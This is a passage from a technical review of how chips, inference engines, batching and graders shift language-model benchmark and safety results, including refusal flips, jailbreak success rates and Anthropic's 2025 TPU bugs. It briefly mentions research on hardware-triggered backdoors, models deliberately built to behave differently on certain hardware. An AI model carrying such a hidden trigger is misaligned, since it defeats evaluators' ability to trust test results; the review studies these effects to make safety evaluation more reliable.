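| Qwen3 235B (FP8) | 87.97% | 88.21% | 25.25% | 24.31% |
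| DeepSeek V3 | 79.98% | 79.64% | 28.87% | 28.57% |

Accuracy differed between chips by 0.24 to 0.94 points. For the six models where Roig made the comparison, changing the sampling temperature on a single chip had a larger effect, between 1.25 and 3.62 points.

Fabrication rates differed between chips by up to 2.58 percentage points. The largest difference was for Qwen3 235B, but its rates also differed by 2.38 points (24.01% and 21.63%) between two servers with the same chip, the H200. Roig concludes that the differences are noise and not an effect of the hardware.

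The MI300X had the lower fabrication rate for six of the seven models in the table. This is only weak evidence of a real difference, because a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight if neither chip had an advantage. The two chips also ran different versions of vLLM, so even a real difference could have come from the software.

The results for Gaudi3 are more limited. Roig lists seven models at temperature 1, only one of which ran on all three makers' chips. Each model's largest accuracy gap between chips was between 0.20 and 1.45 points. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that scored about 34%, had the widest gap.

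DeepSeek V3.1 was an exception. With 32,000 tokens of documents, it fabricated 14.38% of answers on the MI300X at each of the temperatures 0, 0.4 and 0.7. On the H200, it fabricated 6.35% at temperature 0, rising to 8.43% at higher temperatures. Overall accuracy was also 2 to 3 points higher on the H200. With 128,000 tokens of documents, the fabrication rate on the MI300X was an unremarkable 7.71% at temperature 0.

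Roig suspects that different vLLM versions caused the gap, since the one on the AMD servers was about two months older. Roig had previously seen DeepSeek V3.1 do worse on the H200 than on the MI300X, and that difference disappeared once the vLLM versions were controlled. The explanation is plausible, but Roig does not report rerunning the 32,000-token test with matching versions. From that test alone, a reader could conclude that AMD's chip doubles the rate of fabrication.

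Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, and another company, Signal65, provided the NVIDIA and AMD servers. Roig advises businesses to choose chips by cost, availability and speed, saying accuracy will be the same. The accuracy figures support that claim for these models on vLLM, except for DeepSeek V3.1, but the fabrication rates support it less strongly.

*Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (Fuadi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared two older chips, the NVIDIA A100 and the AMD MI210. Jais, an 8-billion-parameter model, gave the same text on both chips for 93.5% of questions, but its answers averaged only 12.5 tokens. OLMoE, whose answers were all 1,024 tokens long, gave the same text for 34%.

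Fuadi and colleagues also tested whether the difference persists after training. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the probabilities of a larger "teacher". They trained the same student twice, once with the teacher on each chip, and kept everything else the same. The two students gave different answers to 431 questions, or 3.1%, of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Their scores were 25.9% and 26.1%, a net difference of fewer than 30 correct answers.

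Repeating the training with the NVIDIA teacher reproduced the first student exactly, so the 431 changes came from the teacher's chip and its software. But the students scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and a model at that level changes its answers easily. Training with the data in a different order changed 2,445 answers but moved the score by only 0.26 points.

### Changing the engine instead of the chip

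A new chip often comes with a different inference engine or engine version. Pape and colleagues isolated the effect of the engine by comparing six engines on a single H100. They ran the same five models on each engine with the same prompts, all in FP16, using greedy decoding and one request at a time.

The largest gap was 16.6 points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the school maths problems of GSM8K. The researchers then repeated that test on an L40, a GPU of a different design:

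| Engine | GSM8K score on H100 | GSM8K score on L40 |
|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.47% | 78.01% |
| vLLM | 78.32% | 78.54% |
| SGLang | 78.24% | 78.92% |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | 78.24% |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 73.31% |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 61.71% |

Changing the GPU moved each engine's score by less than 0.7 points. Ollama scored far below the other engines on both chips because of two default settings. It added a start-of-text marker to the prompt, and removing the marker raised the H100 score by 7.35 points. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens that have already appeared. This hurts performance in maths, where a solution has to repeat the same numbers, and turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.67 points.

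LMDeploy added the same kind of marker. Removing it raised the engine's score by 4.70 points, to the level of SGLang and llama.cpp. The four engines with no such defaults scored within 0.23 points of one another on the H100, so almost none of the 16.6 points came from rounding.

Rounding had a more visible effect on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test with 198 questions. Qwen3 4B scored between 34.8% and 38.9% depending on the engine, although neither of Ollama's defaults had changed its overall GPQA score. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, its scores varied by only 0.38 points. The model solves about 90% of those problems, so it also has fewer borderline cases there.

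Pape and colleagues found that no numerical optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores. For example, stopping the engine from reusing stored results for the start of a prompt raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points in Ollama but lowered it by 0.51 points in llama.cpp.

### AlphaFold 3 on five accelerators and a CPU

Pazienza's study of AlphaFold 3 is the most tightly controlled comparison between chips from different makers. Rounding can change which of five candidate structures AlphaFold 3 selects, just as it can change which token a language model selects.

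Pazienza used five random seeds for each of 60 proteins with a bound small molecule, giving 300 predictions per accelerator. Pazienza preregistered the core analysis and, as a baseline, recompiled the program on the same accelerator.

| Chips compared | Different top structure | After recompiling on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v5e and TPU v6e | 18.0% | 0% |
| Google TPU v6e and NVIDIA L4 | 20.7% | 7.3% (L4) |
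| NVIDIA A100 and H100 | 20.7% | 10.0% (A100) |
| NVIDIA L4 and A100 | 12.0% | 10.0% (A100) |
| NVIDIA L4 and Intel CPU | 19.2% | 7.3% (L4) |

So two NVIDIA GPUs could disagree as often as an NVIDIA GPU and a Google TPU. The L4 and A100 were the only pair in this table whose disagreement was not clearly greater than the effect of recompiling on the A100.

The changes would rarely matter to a biologist. Pazienza counted a prediction as correct if the small molecule was within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its true position and the structure passed a set of validity checks. When the top structure changed between the TPUs, or between the TPU v6e and the L4, the small molecule typically moved by less than 0.2 ångströms. Between 3.3% and 3.7% of predictions switched between correct and incorrect, compared with about 10% when Pazienza changed the random seed. The share of correct predictions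 was between 70% and 71% on all five accelerators.

Many of the changes happened because the two best candidates had nearly equal scores. Pazienza sorted the predictions by the gap between those scores. The top structure differed between the two TPUs in 38% of cases in the fifth of predictions with the smallest gaps, compared with 7% in the fifth with the largest.

The chips agreed closely only when Pazienza ran the main network in FP32 instead of its usual BF16 and also set matrix multiplications to the highest precision. With either change alone, the TPU v6e and the L4 still disagreed on about 20% of predictions. With both, they disagreed on 0.3%, and no pair of the five accelerators disagreed on more than 2.0%. On all five, 70.7% of predictions were then correct. The coordinates still differed slightly in every structure, so the results matched statistically but not bit for bit.

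Small benchmarks were noisy here as well. When Pazienza let AlphaFold 3 choose one structure per protein from all five seeds, the success rates on the TPU v6e and the L4 differed by 6.7 points, or four of the 60 proteins. Just recompiling on the L4 changed its rate by 5 points. On 72 new proteins, the same platform changes moved the rate by at most 1.4 points, or one protein.

The study did not include AMD GPUs, which Google's cloud did not offer, and Google supported it with cloud credits.

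### Why scores barely move when most texts change

Many changed texts still end in the same final answer. When the answer does change, changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right partly cancel out in the score, since there is no reason to expect rounding to favour correct answers.

Suppose that a fraction f of the n answers on a benchmark flip between right and wrong, each in a random direction. There are fn flips, and each one adds or subtracts one correct answer. The net change is typically about √(fn) answers, so the score moves by about

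√(fn)/n = √(f/n).

The table shows what this means if one answer in ten flips, next to the standard error from the choice of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Typical change in score if 10% of answers flip | Standard error at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 30 | 5.8 points | 9.1 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 2.2 points | 3.6 points |
| MATH500 | 500 | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.9 points | 1.4 points |

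It is realistic for a small reasoning model to have one in ten answers flip. The DeepSeek model's score on MATH500 had a standard deviation of 1.04 points, although nearly every text changed. The formula gives that standard deviation if about 11% of the model's answers flip between any two setups.

The formula also helps distinguish rounding from faults. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model's answers in Ollama differed from those in the reference engine on 27% of the problems, or about 360. If those changes had been random in direction, they would have moved the score by about 1.4 points at most. The score fell by 16.6 points, so most of the changes were for the worse, which points to a wrong setting or a bug. A researcher who sees a drop like that after switching chips should check the software before attributing it to rounding.

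The same cancellation appears in *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of how to write prompts for a small model. Its experiments ran on a batch-invariant server, first with an RTX 5090 and then with an RTX PRO 6000, two NVIDIA GPUs of the same generation. On the main test questions, the output differed in 58% of calls, but no configuration's accuracy moved by more than one point. Of the 54 confidence intervals for the change in accuracy, two excluded zero, about as many as expected by chance if they were 95% intervals. All nine conclusions rechecked in the rerun held.

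### When a ranking can reverse

A shift of one or two points can change which of two models ranks higher if their scores are that close. In the tests by Pape and colleagues, the five models ranked in the same order as on the reference engine in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, mostly because the gaps between the models were large.

The exception was GPQA, where the two models swapped places. Qwen3 4B answered 71 questions correctly in the reference engine and 70 in LMDeploy, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered 66 and 71. One likely cause is how LMDeploy handles exact ties between two tokens. The reference engine always picks the token with the lower number in the vocabulary, but LMDeploy picks whichever its parallel threads happen to return. Making LMDeploy follow the reference rule lowered the DeepSeek model's score by seven questions, enough to restore the original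 order.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how often such reversals should happen. If 10% of each model's answers flip on GPQA, each score typically moves by 2.2 points, and the gap between the two models' scores moves by √2 times as much, or 3.2 points. A lead of five questions (2.5 points) would then reverse about one time in five. On a benchmark as large as GSM8K, the same 2.5-point lead would reverse about one time in 50.

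Readers of published results often can't tell whether two scores came from comparable systems. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search conference papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 9,018 whose authors had run open models themselves. Of the 2,257 that provided no code, only 36% named the inference engine. Pape and colleagues recommend publishing the result for each question along with the total, so others can count how many answers changed and in which direction.

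## Do safety evaluations reach the same verdict on different chips?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of refusals, jailbreak resistance or dangerous capabilities on accelerators from different makers. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.) We therefore don't know how often a safety verdict would change between an NVIDIA chip and an AMD one. Indirect evidence suggests that rounding seldom changes whether a model refuses, and that software settings and graders can matter more.

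Roig compared NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips but did not test harmful requests. Fu and colleagues included a Huawei chip but looked only at token probabilities. Pazienza tested AlphaFold 3, which predicts molecular structures and has no refusals to measure. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* reports conclusions that held on a second GPU, but they were about how to write prompts, not safety.

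Outside researchers usually can't compare a commercial model's results across chips, because they send their prompts to the provider's servers and don't choose the chip. *BioDisclose* (2026), which tests how well five such systems resist attempts to extract dangerous biomedical information, treats its results as valid only for the versions available at the time. A provider can change its servers or safety filters without changing the model's name.

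Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* that models can be deliberately built to behave differently on different hardware. Agreement between chips on ordinary models would therefore not rule out that another model had been built this way.

### Batch size and refusals

The best evidence on rounding and refusals comes from four experiments in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026). They vary the batch size, not the chip, but either change can alter the reduction order.

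The first experiment used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, in FP16 with greedy decoding. Kadadekar ran the same prompts at batch sizes from 1 to 32 and counted how often an item's label changed. The safety items were harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions that test for social bias. Capability items, which tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, served as controls. Across 31,410 scored results, 0.51% of safety labels changed, compared with 0.14% of capability labels.

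An automatic scorer had assigned those labels. Kadadekar reviewed 63 of the candidate flips by hand and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The rest were scoring errors, such as cases where the model had refused both times but in different words. This lowered the estimated flip rate for safety items to about 0.16%, or one item in 600. That is close to the 0.14% for capability items, so scoring errors may account for most of the apparent difference between safety and capability items. Only one person did the review, so the corrected figure is uncertain.

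The second experiment extended the test to 15 models and found that safety items were not generally more likely to flip than capability items (they flipped 0.94 times as often). Safety flip rates ranged from 0% to 2.39% across the models. The type of safety training did not predict a model's rate, although 15 models are too few to rule out a connection. Models whose text changed more often also tended to have more flips (a correlation of 0.91), partly because a label can't flip unless the text changes. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 141*, which describes the same 127,224 records, names only one type of GPU, NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000.

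Flips were not consistently dangerous. Among the 15 models, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. In the third experiment, which kept the batch size at 8 and varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of 31 flips went toward unsafe answers. But those 31 came from three test conditions with about ten flips each, so if the same prompts flipped in all three, the evidence amounts to about ten cases. The experiment found no overall effect on safety, though it could reliably detect only a change of 4.7 points or more. Kadadekar could also confirm only 22.1% of the time that the requests had shared a batch.

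The fourth experiment tested the cause. Kadadekar took 55 items that had flipped in the first experiment and reran them on an H100, once with vLLM's standard kernels and once with its batch-invariant ones:

| Kernels | Items | Labels that flipped | Texts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55 | 22 | 25 |
| Batch-invariant | 55 | 0 | 0 |

No text changed with the batch-invariant kernels, so this result doesn't depend on the scorer, and it is strong evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused the flips on that system. Kadadekar had chosen the items because they had flipped before, so the 22 flips can't be used to estimate how often ordinary prompts flip. The other 33 items did not flip again even with the standard kernels, so the set of borderline items may vary from one system to another.

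A change of chip could cause more flips than appeared in these experiments. Cooper and colleagues saw logits change at far more steps when they switched GPUs than when they reran a model on the same one. Kadadekar also used FP16, which has three more significant bits than BF16 and therefore rounding errors about an eighth as large. But the models were small, and larger ones may make fewer close decisions about whether to refuse. The kernel experiment covered one version of vLLM on one type of GPU. The basic design, which runs every prompt under both conditions and includes capability controls, would work equally well for comparing two chips.

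### Jailbreaks and the inference engine

Pape and colleagues, who compared inference engines on maths and science, also ran JailbreakBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They measured the attack success rate, the share of requests that get a harmful answer. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this rate varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines on the same H100. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks on every engine. With vLLM, its attack success rate was 2%, compared with 51.8% for the DeepSeek model, which evidently had many more borderline cases.

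Pape and colleagues report in their appendix that the rates are averages over 12 random seeds, but they do not give the number of prompts or the cause of the spread. The 12 seeds add little information, because greedy decoding with one request at a time gives nearly the same replies every time. The number of different prompts matters more. JailbreakBench's standard set has 100 harmful requests, and if they used that set, the spread amounts to about nine requests.

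Rounding alone could produce much of the 8.9-point spread. On the MATH500 benchmark, about 11% of the same model's answers seemed to flip between any two setups. If 11% of its replies to 100 harmful requests flipped at random, the best and worst of six engines would typically differ by about 6 points. The default settings that lowered some engines' maths scores, such as Ollama's repetition penalty, may also have contributed. Pape and colleagues tested those causes only on maths and science questions, so their results don't show how much of the spread came from settings and how much from rounding.

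Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 136* (2026) reports a much larger gap. On a laptop GPU, the small model Llama 3.2 1B refused 92.5% to 98.3% of jailbreak prompts in Ollama, but only 50% in two other engines, vLLM and TGI. Ollama also ran compressed weights from a different file format, and the template that formats the conversation for the model may have differed too. Chimeraforge considers the template the most likely cause but did not test it separately. Compression seems less likely, since the 4-bit and 8-bit versions in Ollama behaved almost identically.

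vLLM and TGI, which ran the same uncompressed weights, gave that model overall safety scores of 62.8% and 62.5%. Across all three models in the test, though, the two engines disagreed on 4.3% of 1,404 safety labels, or about 60. The flips had mostly cancelled out, as they do on capability benchmarks.

If a model's refusal rate drops by 40 percentage points after a move to another maker's chip, the cause is probably the software rather than rounding. The same is probably true of large drops in benchmark scores.

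### Random seeds and temperature

Refusals also vary when the hardware stays the same. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times on an A100, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. For 18 to 28% of requests, depending on the model, the 20 replies did not all get the same label.

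The table shows the share of requests with at least one different label among the five runs at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Greedy decoding ignores the seed, so the seed did not cause the flips at temperature 0. Larsen attributes them partly to rounding in a server that processed requests in batches, and partly to the judge. The Llama model gave identical text in all five runs for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%.

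These rates are far higher than Kadadekar's 0.16%, but the two studies count different things. Larsen counts a request as a flip if any of five runs gets a different label, and uses three labels, so a change from refusal to partial compliance counts. Merging partial compliance with one of the other two labels reduced the average over all 20 runs from 24.9% to 17.8% or 11.4%, depending on the label. Larsen also did not correct the labels by hand. The studies also used different models and prompts, so neither rate can substitute for the other.

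Some kinds of request were much less stable than others. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. By that standard, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. A benchmark with many borderline requests would probably also be more sensitive to a change of chip.

Sampling complicates any comparison between chips. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run gave the same label as the majority of five runs for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0, but for only 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Two runs at temperature 1.0 would therefore disagree on roughly a tenth of requests or more, even on the same chip. To detect a hardware effect, researchers would need to run each request several times on each chip and show that results differ more between chips than between runs on one chip.

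### When the grader changes its answer

If the judge moves to new hardware along with the model under test, either can cause a flip.

Larsen measured the judge's share of the flips by looking at requests where all five replies at temperature 0 were identical. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such requests with the Llama model and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5, so at least 9 of the 81 flips for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0 came from the judge alone. Larsen left the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably added to the variation.

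Graders can also be classifiers, which assign a probability to each label without writing text. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 small classifiers on tasks such as sentiment and topic, then ran them under different serving conditions. In FP32, changing only the batch size flipped no labels in 226,104 comparisons, but in BF16 it shifted a text's probability by up to 56.7 percentage points.

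A shift like that need not change the label. Kasa and colleagues measure it by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the label probabilities:

TV = ½ Σ |p(label) − p′(label)|.

The most probable label's probability can fall by at most TV, and another label's can rise by at most TV, so the most probable label stays ahead if its lead is greater than 2 × TV. If a grader gives "harmful" 90% and "harmless" 10%, the lead is 80 points, and only a shift of 40 points or more could reverse their order. But many safety filters block a reply when its harm score passes a fixed threshold, such as 20%. A much smaller shift can then change the decision, even if the most probable label stays the same.

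Kasa and colleagues also moved classifiers from FP32 on a GPU to 8-bit integers on a CPU. This changed about 0.3% of labels for classifiers built on BERT, a model for analysing text. For one type of GPT-2 classifier, which compares how probable the text is under each label, it changed 5.6% of labels on average and 39% for the most affected classifier. Both the number format and the chip changed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the hardware.

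The largest effect they found from the way requests were batched came from padding rather than rounding. Software pads short texts with blank tokens so that every text in a batch has the same length. In some GPT-2 classifiers, the padding shifted the position numbers of the real tokens, which gave the model a different input. Changing the amount of padding flipped about one label in five in these classifiers. Two newer pretrained models that handle padding or positions differently showed no flips from padding.

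None of these classifiers graded safety, so the results show that graders can be sensitive to serving conditions but don't measure how sensitive the usual safety graders are. A judge model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict also has many more steps at which rounding could change a token.

Graders also disagree for reasons unrelated to hardware, so a grader that gives the same verdict on every chip can still be wrong. In Chimeraforge's tests of refusals and other safety behaviour, the automatic scorer and a judge model agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested the effect of rewording a grading policy without changing its meaning. On clear-cut cases, the rewording raised four judge models' flip rates by 2.7 to 6.5 percentage points, excluding verdicts that the software could not read. One judge marked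 a correct refusal as unsafe four times in a row, then marked it safe when the policy's clauses were reordered.

Researchers can separate the two sources of flips by saving the replies from both chips and grading them all on one machine. Any remaining difference in verdicts beyond the grader's own variation must then come from the tested model's replies.

### Why rare failures are harder to compare

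Average scores are fairly easy to compare because a benchmark contains many right and wrong answers. But some safety failures occur at most once in a thousand prompts, so a test may contain few or none.

Suppose a model fails on 0.10% of prompts on one chip and 0.15% on another. The number of independent prompts needed on each chip to detect the difference is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

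where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests when the rates are really equal, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 0.10% and 0.15%, n is about 78,000 prompts per chip. With that many prompts, the first chip would have about 78 failures and the second about 117.

The same relative increase is much easier to detect when failures are common. Distinguishing a 20% failure rate from a 30% one takes about 290 prompts per chip. Chimeraforge's refusal and jailbreak tests, with 100 to 120 prompts each, could reliably detect only differences of 16 to 19 percentage points.

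A test of 1,000 independent prompts has a 37% chance of finding no failures on the chip with the 0.10% failure rate, and a 22% chance on the chip with the 0.15% rate. If the test finds no failures on a chip, the true rate there could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

Running the same prompts on both chips can reduce the number of prompts needed, because those with the same outcome on both provide no information about the difference. If the outcome changed on 0.16% of prompts, the rate Kadadekar estimated for batch size, the test would need about 50,000 prompts. Even if every change went in the same direction, it would need about 16,000. Slight variations on one prompt don't count as independent, so researchers can't easily reach these totals by rewording a few hundred requests.

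Rounding alone would probably not raise a failure rate by half. Suppose a sampled failure depends on one token with a probability of 0.10%. Raising that to 0.15% requires a shift of about 0.41 nats, more than six times the median shift that Cooper and colleagues measured between GPUs in BF16. Shifts in opposite directions should also partly cancel over many prompts. A real increase of this size would more likely come from a faulty kernel, a different setting or a missing safety filter.

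The grader is a further problem when failures are rare. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a grader's reported success rate for attacks can differ from the true one. If α is the true failure rate, T the share of real failures that the grader catches and F the share of harmless replies that it wrongly marks as failures, the reported rate is

αT + (1 − α)F.

With α = 0.10%, T = 90% and F = 1%, the reported failure rate is about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten of the reported failures are false. If a change of hardware raised F to 1.1%, the reported rate would rise more than twice as much as if the true failure rate rose to 0.15%. With failures this rare, people would have to check the reported cases before concluding anything about the chip.

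Attackers can also try more than once. For requests that the model complied with in at least one of the 20 runs, Larsen calculated that an attacker would typically need only two attempts to get compliance. For such requests, how often the model complies overall matters more than whether it refuses in a single run on one chip.

### Long agent tasks

Some dangerous-capability evaluations give a model a computer and a goal, such as breaking into a test system, and let it work for hours. A model that carries out such tasks in many steps is called an agent, and it may write tens of thousands of tokens. Two runs on different chips will almost certainly diverge. With the BF16 figures used earlier, a different GPU has about a 0.3% chance of changing any one token, so the first difference would come after about 300 tokens on average.

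After that, the agents may run different commands and get different results. An early change could lead one of them into an approach that fails, but error messages and test results give it chances to recover. Comparing one run on each chip is therefore much like comparing two runs with different random seeds, and detecting an effect of the hardware requires comparing success rates over many runs. No study appears to have measured this effect for dangerous capabilities.

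Results on agent tasks also depend on the computer that runs the agent's commands, which is usually separate from the accelerator. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that an agent solves by typing commands. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with six different limits on memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

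Part of the reason was that the system stopped programs that briefly used too much memory. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5% when Anthropic removed the limits. But most of the gain in score came from allowing more than three times the recommended resources, which let the agent use approaches that would otherwise have run out of memory, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, a set of programming problems that need fewer resources, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.5 points.

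Accelerator speed could have a similar effect. If a task has a time limit, an agent on a slower chip can take fewer steps, even if the chip doesn't change which tokens the model generates. Anthropic noticed that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because response times varied too, but it did not measure this formally. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a slow chip or a tight memory limit could make a model look safer than it would be with better equipment.

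### Pass-or-fail thresholds

Developers use some evaluations to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards or whether they can release it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, for example, notes that capability measurements inform decisions under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A small change in a score matters most to these decisions when the score is near a cutoff.

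On a test the size of GPQA-Diamond, a score typically moves by about 2.2 points if 10% of answers flip. At that flip rate, a model that scores 1 point below the cutoff on one chip has about a one in three chance of crossing it on another. If it scores 5 points below, the chance is about 1%.

Many thresholds are not numerical, though. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose threshold for biological risk is whether a model could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. That developer starts with benchmarks, then compares the model with experts and, if possible, studies people doing safe laboratory work with and without the model's help. A shift of a point or two on one benchmark would probably not decide the final judgement, but it could affect whether the more thorough tests are run, if that depends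 on a benchmark score.

Flaws in a test can affect its results much more than the choice of chip is likely to. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Such errors can produce the same wrong verdict on every chip.

A rule that allows no failures is especially unstable. Suppose a model has a 0.10% chance of failing on any prompt, whichever of two chips it runs on, and it gets one sampled run of 1,000 prompts on each chip. It has a 37% chance of passing on each chip, so about 46% of the time it passes on one and fails on the other, even though the hardware makes no difference.

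## Does the tested system match the one people use?

A developer can test a model on one kind of chip and then run it for the public on several. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), the company runs its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims for the same quality on all three. Customers can reach Claude through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, but they normally can't choose the chip or see which kind produced an answer.

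Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, vary even more. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied a marketplace with 29 hosts, companies that run such models for paying customers. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models were each available from 23 of them. Hosts differ in how much text they accept, how they compress the weights and what safety measures they add. A refusal rate measured at one host may therefore not hold at another, even if both start from the same weights.

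### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Two of them occurred only on TPUs.

| Bug | Where it occurred | Models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | All three services, mainly Anthropic's own | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | TPUs in Anthropic's own service | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
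| Faulty choice of tokens | TPUs in Anthropic's own service | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published |

The first bug was a routing error, not an arithmetic one. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some ordinary requests to servers configured for texts of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests among its servers made this much more common. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon Bedrock, the share of misdirected requests never exceeded 0.18%.

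A configuration error on 25 August caused the corrupted output. An optimisation meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Someone who asked a question in English might get a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The remaining bug is the most relevant to differences between chips. When Claude chooses a token, the software keeps only the most probable candidates, typically enough to cover 99% or 99.9% of the total probability, and draws one at random. It finds them by sorting the candidates by probability. Anthropic splits each model across tens of chips or more, so the sort has to combine numbers from all those chips.

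In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. The model computed its probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector unit works in FP32, so by default the XLA compiler may switch some BF16 operations to FP32 to save time. Two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could therefore run at different precisions and disagree.

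A simplified example shows how rounding can remove the most probable token. Suppose one step computes the highest token probability as 0.5013 in FP32, and the next step keeps only tokens with at least that probability. If the second step uses BF16, that token's probability rounds to 0.5, because the next BF16 number is about 0.5039. Since 0.5 is below the 0.5013 threshold, the software discards the token.

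Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when its engineers rewrote the code to fix the mismatch. Removing the workaround exposed a different bug. To save time, the TPU software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable candidates, but it returned completely wrong results at certain batch sizes and with certain model configurations. The same code worked correctly on CPUs. On TPUs, the error appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

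Anthropic switched to an exact method and moved more of the calculation to FP32, which made the service slightly less efficient. The correction could itself change some outputs, because tokens near the 99% or 99.9% cutoff might now fall on the other side.

These bugs did much more damage than ordinary rounding can. Rounding only swaps tokens that are almost tied, but a bug that discards the top token can replace a nearly certain choice with a poor one. Losing the top token usually makes the answer worse, so these errors don't cancel out in a benchmark score the way rounding errors tend to.

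The distinction is less clear for the December 2024 problem. A small difference between BF16 and FP32 led to a missing token because the code relied on two steps agreeing exactly.

### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic normally checks changes to its servers with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, then tries the changes on a small group of users. These checks did not detect the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

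The routing bug was hard to detect because it affected so few requests. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests will affect about four questions on a 500-question benchmark. Even if the model gets all four wrong as a result, its score falls by only 0.8 points, which is hard to distinguish from the usual variation between runs.

To detect a bug, an evaluation also has to run on an affected service while the bug is present. Neither TPU bug affected Amazon Bedrock or Vertex AI, so an outside evaluator who used Claude through those services would not have encountered either one. An evaluation in July would have missed all three bugs. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use, and that it has developed tests that better distinguish working from broken versions of a model.

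Some users had a much worse experience than average, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. An agent that sends hundreds of requests during one task could have spent most of the task on the wrong server, while other agents had no trouble.

User complaints were the first sign of trouble, but Anthropic struggled to interpret them. The bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to a routine change made that day.

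Anthropic's account describes worse answers but no change in refusals. It is good evidence that a leading developer's tests can miss a fault on one kind of chip, but it is not evidence that such a fault has ever changed a safety verdict.

### One model at many hosts

Comparisons of hosts show how the same open-weight model performs on different companies' systems. In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. It ran the test 32 times at each host. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, lists the median scores from the first test and from an update a few days later:

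| Host | First test | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras and five others | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
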